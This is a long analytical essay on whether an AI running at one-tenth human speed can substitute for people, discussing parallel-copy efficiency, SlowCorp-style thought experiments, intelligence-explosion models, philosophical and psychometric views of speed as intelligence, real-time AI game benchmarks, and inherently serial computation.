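Economists often combine these losses into one number, the parallel exponent λ. If N copies each run at speed s, measured as a fraction of human speed, then

output = s × N^λ

with the output of one real-time copy as the unit. When λ is 1, the copies' work adds up perfectly. When it is 0, extra copies add nothing. Speed has no such exponent, because a team whose members all think twice as fast gets through the same steps, the same meetings and the same wasted effort in half the time.

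Total compute is proportional to s × N. An owner who keeps it fixed, slows every copy tenfold and runs ten times as many gets

new output ÷ old output = 0.1 × 10^λ = 0.1^(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.7 this comes to 0.50, so half the output is lost. At λ = 0.3 it comes to 0.20, so output falls to a fifth. The exchange loses no output only if λ = 1, which is what the throughput formula assumes. Fully offsetting a tenfold slowdown takes 10^(1/λ) times as many copies, which is 27 times as many at λ = 0.7 and more than 2,000 times as many at λ = 0.3.

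Working around the clock helps, but less than it did when the copies' work added up. One copy at one-tenth speed does 42 per cent as much work in a week as a full-time employee, so N copies match the employee when 0.42 × N^λ = 1.

| λ | Output left after slowing tenfold at fixed compute | Copies at one-tenth speed to match one full-time employee | Compute they use (one real-time copy = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
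| 1.0 | 100% | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 4.2 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 8.7 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 77 | 7.7 |

At λ = 0.3, the slow copies use nearly twice the compute of one real-time copy to do one employee's work, while a real-time copy that also never stopped would do the work of 4.2 employees. The gap is much smaller at λ = 0.7, where 3.5 slow copies do one employee's work with about a third of the compute of a real-time copy. When λ is above about 0.38, a computer that could run one real-time copy will match an employee even if it runs ten slow copies instead.

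The table applies to copies that work together on one project. If each copy has its own unrelated job, λ is close to 1. The formula also assumes that only thinking speed limits how fast the work gets done, which is often false.

### SlowCorp

Most of the recent argument about speed and numbers concerns how much faster AI research would go if AI systems replaced the human researchers. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, starts with the opposite case, in which the researchers become slower. It describes three hypothetical companies that use the same total compute but have very different amounts of time to think.

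| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

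SlowCorp has a week for research where NormalCorp has a year, which represents staff who think about 50 times more slowly. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's results. AutomatedCorp's staff think 50 times faster than people, which is at least as large a step up, so Greenblatt and Lifland expect AutomatedCorp to speed up progress by at least 10 times, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who thinks slowness would severely limit SlowCorp but doubts that speed would help AutomatedCorp much has to explain why progress would depend on speed below the human level but not above it.

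To allow for the problems of large teams, they assume that λ is about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 staff and only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Growing from 800 to 4,000 staff then multiplies the output of their labour by 3.1, and growing from 4,000 to 200,000 multiplies it by 3.2. Making everyone think 50 times faster multiplies it by 50. Apart from any gain in quality, AutomatedCorp therefore gets most of its advantage from speed, even though it has 50 times as many staff.

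Greenblatt and Lifland admit that the two steps are not quite symmetrical. People lose much of a week to getting started, so SlowCorp may do less than a fiftieth of a year's work. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp only brings everyone else up to their level, and a few exceptional people may matter more than a better average. A company that already balances its spending on staff and chips may also lose more from a shortage of labour than it gains from a glut. For example, a wheat farm would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that this last effect is large, because research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 and researchers kept finding uses for it.

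They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans but have similar computers. The aliens could run the same thought experiment, and to them an ordinary human company would look much like AutomatedCorp. The aliens would be wrong to conclude that faster thinking was useless, and humans have no better reason to conclude it unless they know something specific about how labour and compute combine at human speed. Without such knowledge, this is a good argument against assuming that the human pace is special.

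A commenter on the SlowCorp post raises a different objection, that today's AI companies use methods not designed for anything like SlowCorp's 625,000 chips per researcher. A company that had always had so many chips and so little labour would have automated far more of its work and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but less hampered than a SlowCorp that appeared overnight. The same applies to slow brain-equivalent models. Their first employers would have to fit them into offices designed around people, but later employers could organize the work around long waits.

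### When experiments set the pace

Another objection is that experiments, rather than thinking, limit the pace of AI research. A researcher who thinks 50 times faster still has to wait for training runs to finish. One commenter on the post argues that the scarce resource is experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of such experiments has hardly increased. The rise of seven orders of magnitude therefore doesn't show that researchers can make good use of any mixture of labour and chips.

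The reply in the comments is that lessons from experiments on smaller models should carry over to larger ones, at least in part. The commenter doubts this. If a model as weak as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, can't learn to reason at all, nobody could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on it. Both sides think AutomatedCorp might avoid this problem by aiming for a smaller model. It would give up perhaps three orders of magnitude of training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of progress in algorithms, but its researchers could run many experiments on models close to the target size. Neither side has data on how well lessons from small experiments carry over.

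Researchers disagree about how seriously compute would limit AI progress. It came up as a possible limit 11 times in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some participants considered it an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, and others considered it a physical barrier to explosive growth. Two said that AI systems could easily produce many ideas and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad. If only an experiment can do that, extra copies just add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

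Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put numbers on both limits. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, while the compute for experiments stays the same. They assume the pace of software progress rises with the square root of cognitive labour, because experiments account for the other half of the input. They also assume extra researchers get in each other's way, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect, and set the parameter for this effect, λ, at 0.6.

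- Thinking 30 times faster multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5.
- Running 30 times as many copies multiplies it by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8.
- Together they multiply it by about 15.

In this model, experiments make both speed and numbers less valuable. If the number of copies stays the same, a tenfold slowdown reduces progress by a factor of 3.2 rather than 10. If the owner runs ten times as many copies to compensate, the loss is a factor of 1.6 rather than 2.5. Experiments strengthen the case for slow machines much as waiting for people does. Speed is still worth more than extra copies, though, because the square root applies equally to both kinds of labour.

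The SlowCorp guesses fit this model well. With Greenblatt and Lifland's values of λ, the labour at AutomatedCorp is worth about 160 times NormalCorp's. The square root of 160 is 12.6, which falls between their minimum of 10 and their best guess of 20. This supports the model only weakly, because both sets of numbers are largely judgement and because Greenblatt and Lifland reviewed Davidson and Houlden's paper. Other methods in Davidson and Houlden's paper give estimates from 5 to 417 times, though not all for equally capable AI systems. The paper's final range is 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

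The stepping-on-toes effect also matters once better software lets the company run even more AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden multiply λ by the 0.5 for experiments to get 0.3, which means that doubling the number of researchers all at once makes software progress 23 per cent faster. The 0.3 determines how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Progress speeds up only if software doubles more than once for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and they put the figure at 1.2, just above that threshold. Their simulation measures better software in copies, so it converts a gain in thinking speed into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. With λ at 0.6, doubling the speed would be worth as much as having 3.2 times as many copies.

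### How weak the evidence for λ is

All these results depend on a number that hardly anyone has measured for AI. Davidson and Houlden say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for their value of 0.6. Greenblatt and Lifland chose 0.7 and 0.3 to be cautious, rather than deriving them from data. A commenter on their post describes 0.4 as about the harshest penalty anyone has proposed and believes it came from studies of software engineering, but doesn't name the studies.

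The best data come from economics. Sequeira and Neves (2020, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*) combined published estimates of how much new knowledge extra research resources produce. The average exponent was only about 0.2, so ten times the resources would yield 1.6 times the new knowledge. Davidson and Houlden link to this study when they introduce this effect, but they use a value three times as high. If 0.2 applied to copies of an AI model, a tenfold slowdown at fixed compute would cut output by a factor of 6.3, and it would take 77 slow copies to do a full-time employee's share of a joint project.

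There are good reasons not to apply the estimate so directly. Sequeira and Neves found some publication bias, and the estimates depend heavily on method. They tend to be higher when economists count researchers, and lower when they use population as a stand-in or look only at rich countries. The effect of more scientists on a country's stock of ideas is also a poor guide to how ten copies of one program would share a task.

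Trammell points out that AI copies should be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge without years of training and can share code and experiment logs. But they also think alike, so they may make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. He expects developers to make copies more diverse eventually, perhaps more so than human teams.

He also proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The time limit matters because a problem also gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and without a limit researchers would confuse that effect with the inefficiency of working in parallel.

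Until someone runs such experiments, the size of the advantage from speed is largely a guess, but it is much more certain that speed has the advantage. If λ is below 1, a faster copy is worth more than the extra copies the same compute could run. On a shared project, λ would reach 1 only if the copies gained as much from specializing as they lost to duplicated work and meetings.

### A ceiling on parallel work

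A fixed λ may even overstate what large numbers of slow copies can do. At λ = 0.3, a million copies produce 63 times as much as one, and output keeps rising however many more the owner adds. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

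Trammell calls whatever sets the ceiling "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once. Another of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. At any moment, the useful research effort is the effort available or the amount that existing tools can put to use, whichever is smaller.

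Adding copies can speed up AI research only so far, for two reasons. First, training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations in which each step depends on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but only an advance such as faster chips makes each run shorter. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

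This matters for forecasts of a technological singularity, in which progress accelerates without limit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that AI software has probably improved fast enough, relative to the growth in research effort, for AI that improves AI to set off a runaway process. Trammell thinks that such estimates leave out how quickly the ceiling rises, and distinguishes three cases:

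1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The ceiling then never matters, and the usual forecast stands.
2. It improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort. The explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

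He doesn't say which case is most likely, but he still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. Other economists are less worried about bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough, and one of its simulations reaches a singularity within six years. But faster automation doesn't remove Trammell's limit, which would remain even if AI could do every task. Forethought's suggestion that better algorithms could shorten experiments and training runs addresses the limit more directly, because shorter runs would reduce the waiting.

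Tools can keep only so many copies usefully busy. Someone who owns three or four slow copies is nowhere near that limit, but a laboratory or government that hopes to replace thousands of fast minds with millions of slow ones might reach it. Past the limit, adding slow copies achieves nothing, and the remaining options are better tools and faster copies.

### When extra thinking time helps at all

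Speed has limits of its own, which the writer Gwern explores in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. People who enter the chamber, which comes from a Japanese cartoon, live through a year while one day passes outside, but they can't leave early, send messages or receive supplies. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. Occupants still age normally, so a student who earned several doctorates in two weeks of outside time would come out 14 years older. Researchers would soon need a book or a colleague's answer that they couldn't get, and with nobody outside to criticize them, they could spend months on a mistake.

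The chamber, in which a year passes during one day outside, is worth its price mainly when being first brings most of the reward. A hedge fund might pay millions for a year of research overnight. Pure mathematicians could do their work inside, but Gwern doubts they are usually in enough of a hurry to justify the cost. For a calculation that splits easily, 365 cheap computers running for a day outside do as well as one running for a year inside. Even when the chamber helps, Amdahl's law means that any work left outside limits the total speedup. Programmers could return after a day with a year's worth of new features, but their company would still have to test them and send them to customers.

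Most of these drawbacks disappear for a whole brain emulation. It can use the internet, order what it needs, move to another task while it waits and study for decades without ageing. At 365 times human speed, a web page that loads in one second takes more than six minutes of the emulation's time. That is annoying, but far better than waiting up to a year for the chamber door to open. An idle emulation can also slow itself down to save power. Gwern suspects that people who dismiss the value of fast minds are picturing them locked in the chamber.

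A mind at one-tenth of human speed has the reverse experience. The same page appears in a tenth of a second of its own time, and colleagues seem to answer almost before it has finished asking, but everyone else has to wait for it. Gwern mentions the possibility that the first emulations will run far below real time, because researchers will build them as soon as any computer can run them at all, and that they will be "completely uncompetitive" research projects. If scanning a brain turns out to be the harder problem, however, emulations could arrive long after the hardware is ready and might be fast from the start.

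Gwern also applies Amdahl's law to people who work with specialized software. As the software gets faster, the person directing it comes to account for nearly all the time a job takes. A company in a hurry then has a strong reason to replace that person with an AI that directs the software even slightly better. An AI that thinks as well as the person but ten times more slowly would make the job take nearly ten times as long.

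## The case that speed is part of intelligence

Anyone who describes an AI as thinking as well as a person but ten times more slowly is assuming that it is as intelligent as the person and only finishes the same work later. People on both sides of the argument about copies usually accept that assumption. Others reject it because they think a mind has to keep up with its surroundings, and that one that can't is less intelligent, however good its eventual answers are.

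### A mind that cannot keep up

In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) wrote that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. He was answering John Searle, who argued that a computer could never have a mind just by running the right program. Dennett thought it could, if the program ran fast enough. He argued that a creature that can't work out what is changing around it in time to fend for itself is not practically intelligent, however complex it is.

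Dennett imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. For that reason alone, he says, we may call the fast one "literally a mind" but not the slow one.

He thinks a mind has to be fast relative to the events around it, not above some critical number of operations a second. If everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, but in our world that slowed mind would be "worse than moronic". He also imagines a defender of President Reagan's planned missile shield who insists that engineers could certainly write the right control program, although it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile.

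All of these slowdowns are more than tenfold, but even a tenfold slowdown is enough to fail at ordinary tasks. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes one second to notice a child and start braking travels 28 metres in that time, while a driver who reacts at one-tenth the speed travels 280. Someone who normally answers a question after two seconds would answer after twenty, when the conversation has moved on. Running more copies would not help the slow driver, because each copy would also brake too late.

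Bostrom used conversation in a similar way when he defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The scientific community can do many things that no individual can, but he doesn't count it as a superintelligence, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. Its high throughput doesn't make up for replies that take months. The example doesn't isolate speed, however, because Bostrom also denies that a community is an intellect.

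A recent experiment isolates speed better. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on six types of computer game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, under two conditions. In one, the game paused while the model was thinking. In the other, it kept running and the model's last action stayed in effect. The language model GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond, and a model called Jev took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six types when the games paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. The program, tasks and rules were the same in both conditions, so the slower model's better judgement helped it very little when the games didn't pause. Quick answers were not enough either, since no model averaged more than 17 points.

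Dennett's claim is narrower than it sounds. He says that if computers turned out to be too slow to run the right program in our world, this would crush the hopes of engineers trying to build a humanoid robot, but AI scientists could still say they had uncovered the essence of mentality. He takes this possibility seriously. He cites an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the same as Carlsmith's best guess, but thinks the true figure might be far higher if neurons use their molecules to compute. He is willing to bet that any robot as quick-witted as C-3PO in *Star Wars* would have an organic brain controlling it. Even on Dennett's view, a brain-equivalent model running at one-tenth speed would show that the program was right, but it would fail as an agent wherever events moved too fast for it.

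### Speed in tests of human intelligence

Psychologists have long measured mental speed. The most widely used classification of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, groups them by how people's test scores vary together. One standard version, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces, lists 16 broad abilities beneath a single factor for general intelligence. Three of the 16 are kinds of speed: how fast a person does simple mental tasks, how fast they react and decide, and how fast they move.

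Other parts of the field treat speed as separate from intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, note that psychologists usually divide tests into speed tests and potential tests and put intelligence tests in the second category, because many hard problems seem to be beyond a dull person even with unlimited time. Most IQ tests still have a time limit, so speed affects the score indirectly. Researchers also disagree about how closely intelligence is related to inspection time, a measure of how quickly someone can perceive a small difference.

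Even a strong correlation between mental speed and reasoning ability would not prove that speed is part of intelligence. People who think quickly might also reason well because some feature of a healthy brain helps with both. In that case, we could infer little from the correlation about a machine that runs a good brain slowly, because slowing the machine changes only the brain's pace.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, apply the same theory to machines. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they score it in ten domains worth 10 per cent each. Speed is one of the ten. It consists of ten tests worth 1 per cent each:

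- searching text or images for a target
- comparing items
- reading
- writing
- simple arithmetic
- reacting to a single expected signal
- reacting to one of several possible signals
- noticing small differences
- judging which of two things is larger, earlier and so on
- moving a pointer

An AI earns one point for each test on which it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, including any time it spends "thinking". GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) both scored 3 out of 10, earning points for reading, writing and arithmetic. Their overall scores were 27 and 57 per cent. The project's website still shows only these two models, so we can't infer much about current systems from the scores, but the scoring rule is still useful for thinking about slow systems.

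Suppose a person would score 100 per cent, and a computer runs an exact copy of that person at one-tenth speed. The copy would probably lose all ten points for speed. It could lose up to eight more in other domains: six for tasks such as rapidly listing uses for a pencil, one for scanning complicated images, and one for conversation without long delays. It would score between 82 and 90 per cent, far above GPT-5 but short of the 100 per cent that Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI. Because each test is pass or fail, a copy running a million times slower than the person would lose the same points on the speed tests as one running at half speed. The framework therefore makes speed a condition of human-level intelligence but does not show how much a tenfold slowdown matters.

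The 10 per cent weight is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable and that a single total can hide a critical failure. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat a complete failure of speed the same as a complete failure of long-term memory. To Reynolds, a system that can't retain anything new lacks part of what makes up intelligence, and a slow system doesn't lack it in the same way. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead makes a failure of speed count for more. It combines scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and so falls close to zero if any of them does. GPT-5's three passes and seven failures give an ordinary average of 30 out of 100 for speed but a geometric mean of 0.01, because excellent reading speed can't compensate for very poor reaction times under this method.

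Reynolds's objection is more persuasive for a slow brain-equivalent model than for GPT-5. An owner can make the slow model faster by moving it to a faster computer, without teaching it anything or changing its program, but a faster computer wouldn't give GPT-5 a long-term memory.

### The same behaviour at a different speed

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) asks whether a program is more intelligent than another that behaves the same way but runs more slowly. Hutter notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, so intelligence must include something other than speed, but he concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

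He makes more progress by separating the speed of the agent from the speed of its environment. If both double in speed, only an outside observer with a clock could tell. Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. That doesn't necessarily make the agent less intelligent, because it gets more information for each decision. For example, someone with very slow colleagues would get more done if the colleagues sped up, though from that person's point of view this is the same as slowing down themselves. Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to reflect on each observation but fewer observations to reflect on.

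A machine at one-tenth speed therefore sees ten times as much happen between one thought and the next. The extra information could help it decide whether to invest in a company, but if it were driving, it could crash before it decided how to react. Hutter agrees that slowing an agent down makes its decisions less intelligent when time is measured by the environment's clock.

Hutter's question about the two programs assumes that they behave in the same way. They do if their surroundings stay the same until they respond, as in chess by post. When the surroundings keep changing, as in traffic, the slow program responds to a situation that has already passed. Its late response changes what happens next, so the two programs soon receive different information and act differently, even if they compute exactly the same function. This explains much of the apparent disagreement between Dennett and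 Hutter, since Dennett has changing surroundings in mind and Hutter's question assumes ones that stay the same until the program responds.

The formal definition of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg also assumes that the environment waits for the agent to act. It treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and it scores an agent by the rewards it collects as the agent and the environment take turns. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out, so an agent that takes a century over each turn gets the same score as one that takes a second.

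Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a practical test that would work for any person, animal or machine, however fast or slow, and they found that they couldn't leave time out. They considered several ways to include it:

- A time limit on each action is simple, but no single limit suits every kind of creature.
- A fixed interval for each turn forces fast agents to wait and makes the test inefficient.
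- A limit on the whole session lets each agent choose its own pace, but adding up the rewards favours an agent that acts very quickly and does only slightly better than chance.

They chose the time limit on the whole session and averaged the rewards over the number of actions. This created another loophole, because an agent could act at random until it got lucky and then stop. They closed it by making the score depend on when the agent last acted. If an agent takes 20 actions in the first 15 minutes of an hour and then stops, only the first five count.

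Under these rules, a machine at one-tenth speed doesn't lose points just for taking fewer actions. But it has fewer chances to discover how each environment works, so it will probably still score lower in a short session. The test can also adapt its pace and difficulty during the session to suit both slow and fast subjects.

The test has not settled how much speed should count. In a later paper, *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that their prototype did not measure intelligence properly. They also give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could communicate only slowly and in a limited way. This would have severely handicapped him on an ordinary intelligence test, but it was no reason to deny his intelligence. Hawking's output was slow, and nothing suggests that his thinking was, but his case does show that a long wait for an answer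 is weak evidence about the mind that produced it.

### Why slowness needs a limit

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also included time because, if a test ignores it, exhaustive search is enough and building an intelligent machine becomes too easy.

Chess is the standard example. A computer can play perfectly by listing every legal move, every reply to each move and so on to the end of the game, then working backwards to find the move that leads to the best result against the best replies. This method, called minimax, takes only a few lines of code. If each position has about 30 legal moves and a game lasts 80 turns, counting both players, there are 30^80, or about 10^118, possible games. A computer that checked 10^15 of them every second would need about 10^96 years to choose its first move.

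If "equivalent but slow" has no limit, this brute-force chess program has been at least the equal of every grandmaster since somebody first wrote it down. Hutter's AIXI is a more general example. It is a mathematical recipe for an agent that makes the best possible decisions in any environment. No computer can carry out the recipe exactly in any finite time, so even "superhuman but slow" would be too generous a description. Calling a machine equivalent to a brain is informative only if the claim includes a limit on how slow the machine may be, and a factor of ten is strict enough to rule out this kind of brute force.

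### The argument about 1997 chess engines

A limit still doesn't guarantee that a slow machine thinks like a slow person. The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) disputes the idea that AI models think many orders of magnitude faster than people. One commenter replied that whenever AI has managed to do a task, it has done it far faster than humans. Another could think of no clear case in which a machine was better than people but slower.

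Erdil gave the chess engines of 1997 as an example. That year the supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Engines on ordinary computers were rated only 2,400 to 2,500, below the best humans, but Erdil said they could play at the top level if they had orders of magnitude more time than their opponents. He also thought the commenter's claim was true only because of how people talk. Nobody announced that AI could play Go when programs were as good as a strong amateur, although it would have been just as accurate to say that they played at a superhuman level very slowly.

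The commenter replied that humans would have gained more from the extra time. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, experts analyse a few important lines very deeply. Engines of that period looked at far more positions but chose them less well, and the number of positions multiplied with each extra turn they looked ahead. If an engine checks every line and each position has 30 possible moves, ten times as much time isn't enough to look even one more turn ahead. Real engines do better by skipping many lines, but the number of positions still multiplies with each turn. The commenter believed that engines had a chance only in fast games, where people had no time to plan, and doubted that a pre-Deep Blue engine would have beaten the best humans at any equal time limit. Home computers might also have run out of memory before they could use the extra time. The commenter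 considered the case trivial if the machine had unlimited time and the human had a normal clock.

Erdil answered that we should expect a slower player to lose at equal time limits. A human slowed tenfold would show the same pattern.

He is right that a slowed human would lose at every equal time limit. The pattern would still differ from the engine's in one important respect. The slowed human would always need ten times as long to match the original, whether the original had three minutes for a move or three days. In symbols, a machine is a person slowed to speed s only if

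machine's result in time t = person's result in time s × t

for every t, with the same s each time.

Invented numbers can show how an engine might fail this condition. Suppose that at three minutes a move, the person has a rating of 2,700 and the engine 2,450, and that each doubling of thinking time adds 100 points for the person but only 50 for the engine. The engine needs five doublings to reach 2,700, so it is 32 times slower than the person. If the person takes 48 minutes a move, their rating rises to 3,100. To match that, the engine needs 13 doublings, or about 17 days a move, which makes it 512 times slower. No single number describes how much slower the engine is, because it thinks in a different and less efficient way.

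Nobody in the exchange produced results from actual games, and the claim about correspondence players was a recollection, so the exchange doesn't establish how quickly the engines of 1997 fell behind. Regardless, a slow equivalent of a person must improve with more time as a person does. A program that matches an hour of human work in ten hours, but can't match a month of human work however long it runs, is not a human mind at one-tenth speed. An accurate whole brain emulation should meet this condition automatically, but a brain-equivalent model that works differently inside has to demonstrate it on long tasks as well as short ones.

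### Deadlines on each response and deadlines on the result

Suppose a machine does meet that condition, at one-tenth of human speed. Whether its slowness makes it incapable of a task or just late depends on the kind of deadline. Some tasks, such as driving, boxing or holding a conversation, require each response on time, and a single late reaction can ruin everything that follows. Other tasks, such as writing a book, have a deadline only for the finished result, so long pauses along the way don't matter if the work is done on time.

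In either case, the machine succeeds if the time available is at least ten times what a person needs. The table uses illustrative times.

| Task | Deadline on | A person needs | Time available | Machine at one-tenth speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a child | Each response | 1 second | 2 seconds | 10 seconds: too late |
| Answering in conversation | Each response | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 20 seconds: too late |
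| A move in chess by post | Each response | 2 hours | 3 days | 20 hours: in time |
| Tomorrow's weather forecast | Result | 6 hours | 24 hours | 60 hours: too late |
| Reviewing a contract | Result | 8 hours | 2 weeks | 80 hours: in time |

A deadline on each response does no harm if it is generous, as in postal chess, and a deadline on the result can be too tight, as with the weather forecast. But only a deadline on the result lets the owner make up for a slow machine by running it through the night or, if the calculation can be divided, by sharing the work among copies. Neither would help the machine respond in time to the child in the road.

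Evaluations of AI have often hidden differences in speed. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, point out that many simulators freeze while a model thinks, which can make slow planners look better than they are. They instead advance the simulation by the time the model spent thinking. If a model thinks for three seconds about a scene that runs at 30 frames a second, the scene advances 90 frames before the model acts.

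In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that moved on after a fixed amount of model output, whether or not the model had decided what to do. At the slowest pace, the model could write 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before each step of the game, and at the fastest only 4,000. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 at the slowest pace and 0.05 at the fastest, even though this eightfold change in relative speed is slightly smaller than the tenfold slowdown at issue here. Every step of these games had a deadline, so the result is not evidence about writing reports.

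A quick agent that thought only briefly kept up with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the tasks became harder. Running it alongside the planner, so that it could act on the planner's unfinished reasoning, gave the best results under pressure. The combination still scored 0.58 at the fastest pace.

A slow mind can also do its thinking beforehand. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections while the games were paused and write instructions for Jev to follow. Jev then played alone, and two rounds of this raised its average score from 13.5 to 24.2. Only playing the game put a deadline on each response, so the slow model could help by writing instructions even though it was hopeless at playing by itself.

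Preparation works best when the situation is predictable. Wen and colleagues also tried having the planner write a program in advance to choose the moves. This helped in a game about crossing a road, which has a simple solution, but did worse than choosing moves directly in the other two games. One of those required the player to work out what a partner in a kitchen was trying to do, which the planner couldn't easily reduce to a set of rules.

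## What AI systems gain from longer runs and from more copies

When only the finished result has a deadline, the owner of a slow machine can run one copy for longer or several copies at once. How often several copies can replace a longer run depends on the problem and the model, and researchers have studied both.

### Problems whose steps must come in order

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They compare easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled in independently, so ten people could each take a few. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of reasoning. Adding people would speed up work on a stack of easy puzzles, but not on a single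 hard puzzle that takes the same total work.

Their formal definition uses circuits, which are layers of simple switches. The switches in a layer all work at once, but each layer has to wait for the one before. The width of a circuit therefore corresponds to the number of processors, and its depth to the time the calculation takes. A problem is parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Any other problem is inherently serial. Going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles the logarithm, so the depth for a parallel problem might rise from 10 layers to 20. For a problem that a computer has to work through input by input, the depth might rise from a thousand layers to a million.

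One of their examples is Rule 110, which turns a row of 0s and 1s into a new row. Each new cell depends on the old cell in the same position and its two neighbours. It becomes 0 if all three are 1, or if the old cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Starting from a single 1, with 0s beyond both ends, the rule gives:

| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
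| 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 |

For instance, the fifth cell of row 3 is 0 because the three cells above it in row 2 are all 1. Six processors could fill in a whole row at once, one cell each, but none of them could start on row 4 until row 3 was finished. Anyone who simply applies the rule needs a thousand updates to reach row 1,000, however many processors they have.

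The question of whether a much faster method exists extends beyond Rule 110. Mathematicians have proved that the rule can carry out any computation, and many problems of this type are "P-complete". An efficient parallel method for one P-complete problem would provide one for every problem that computers can solve in a reasonable time. Complexity theorists widely believe that this is impossible, but no one has proved it, so Liu and colleagues had to assume it. They also hypothesize that the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decision-making and mathematical question answering are inherently serial. They prove narrower claims, including that some decision problems require serial computation for good decisions. They also prove that extra steps don't let diffusion models, which refine an output over many steps, solve inherently serial problems if the network inside has a fixed depth.

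Language models face a similar limit, because a single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers. They can get around it by writing out their reasoning. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so a model can take as many steps in sequence as it has time for.

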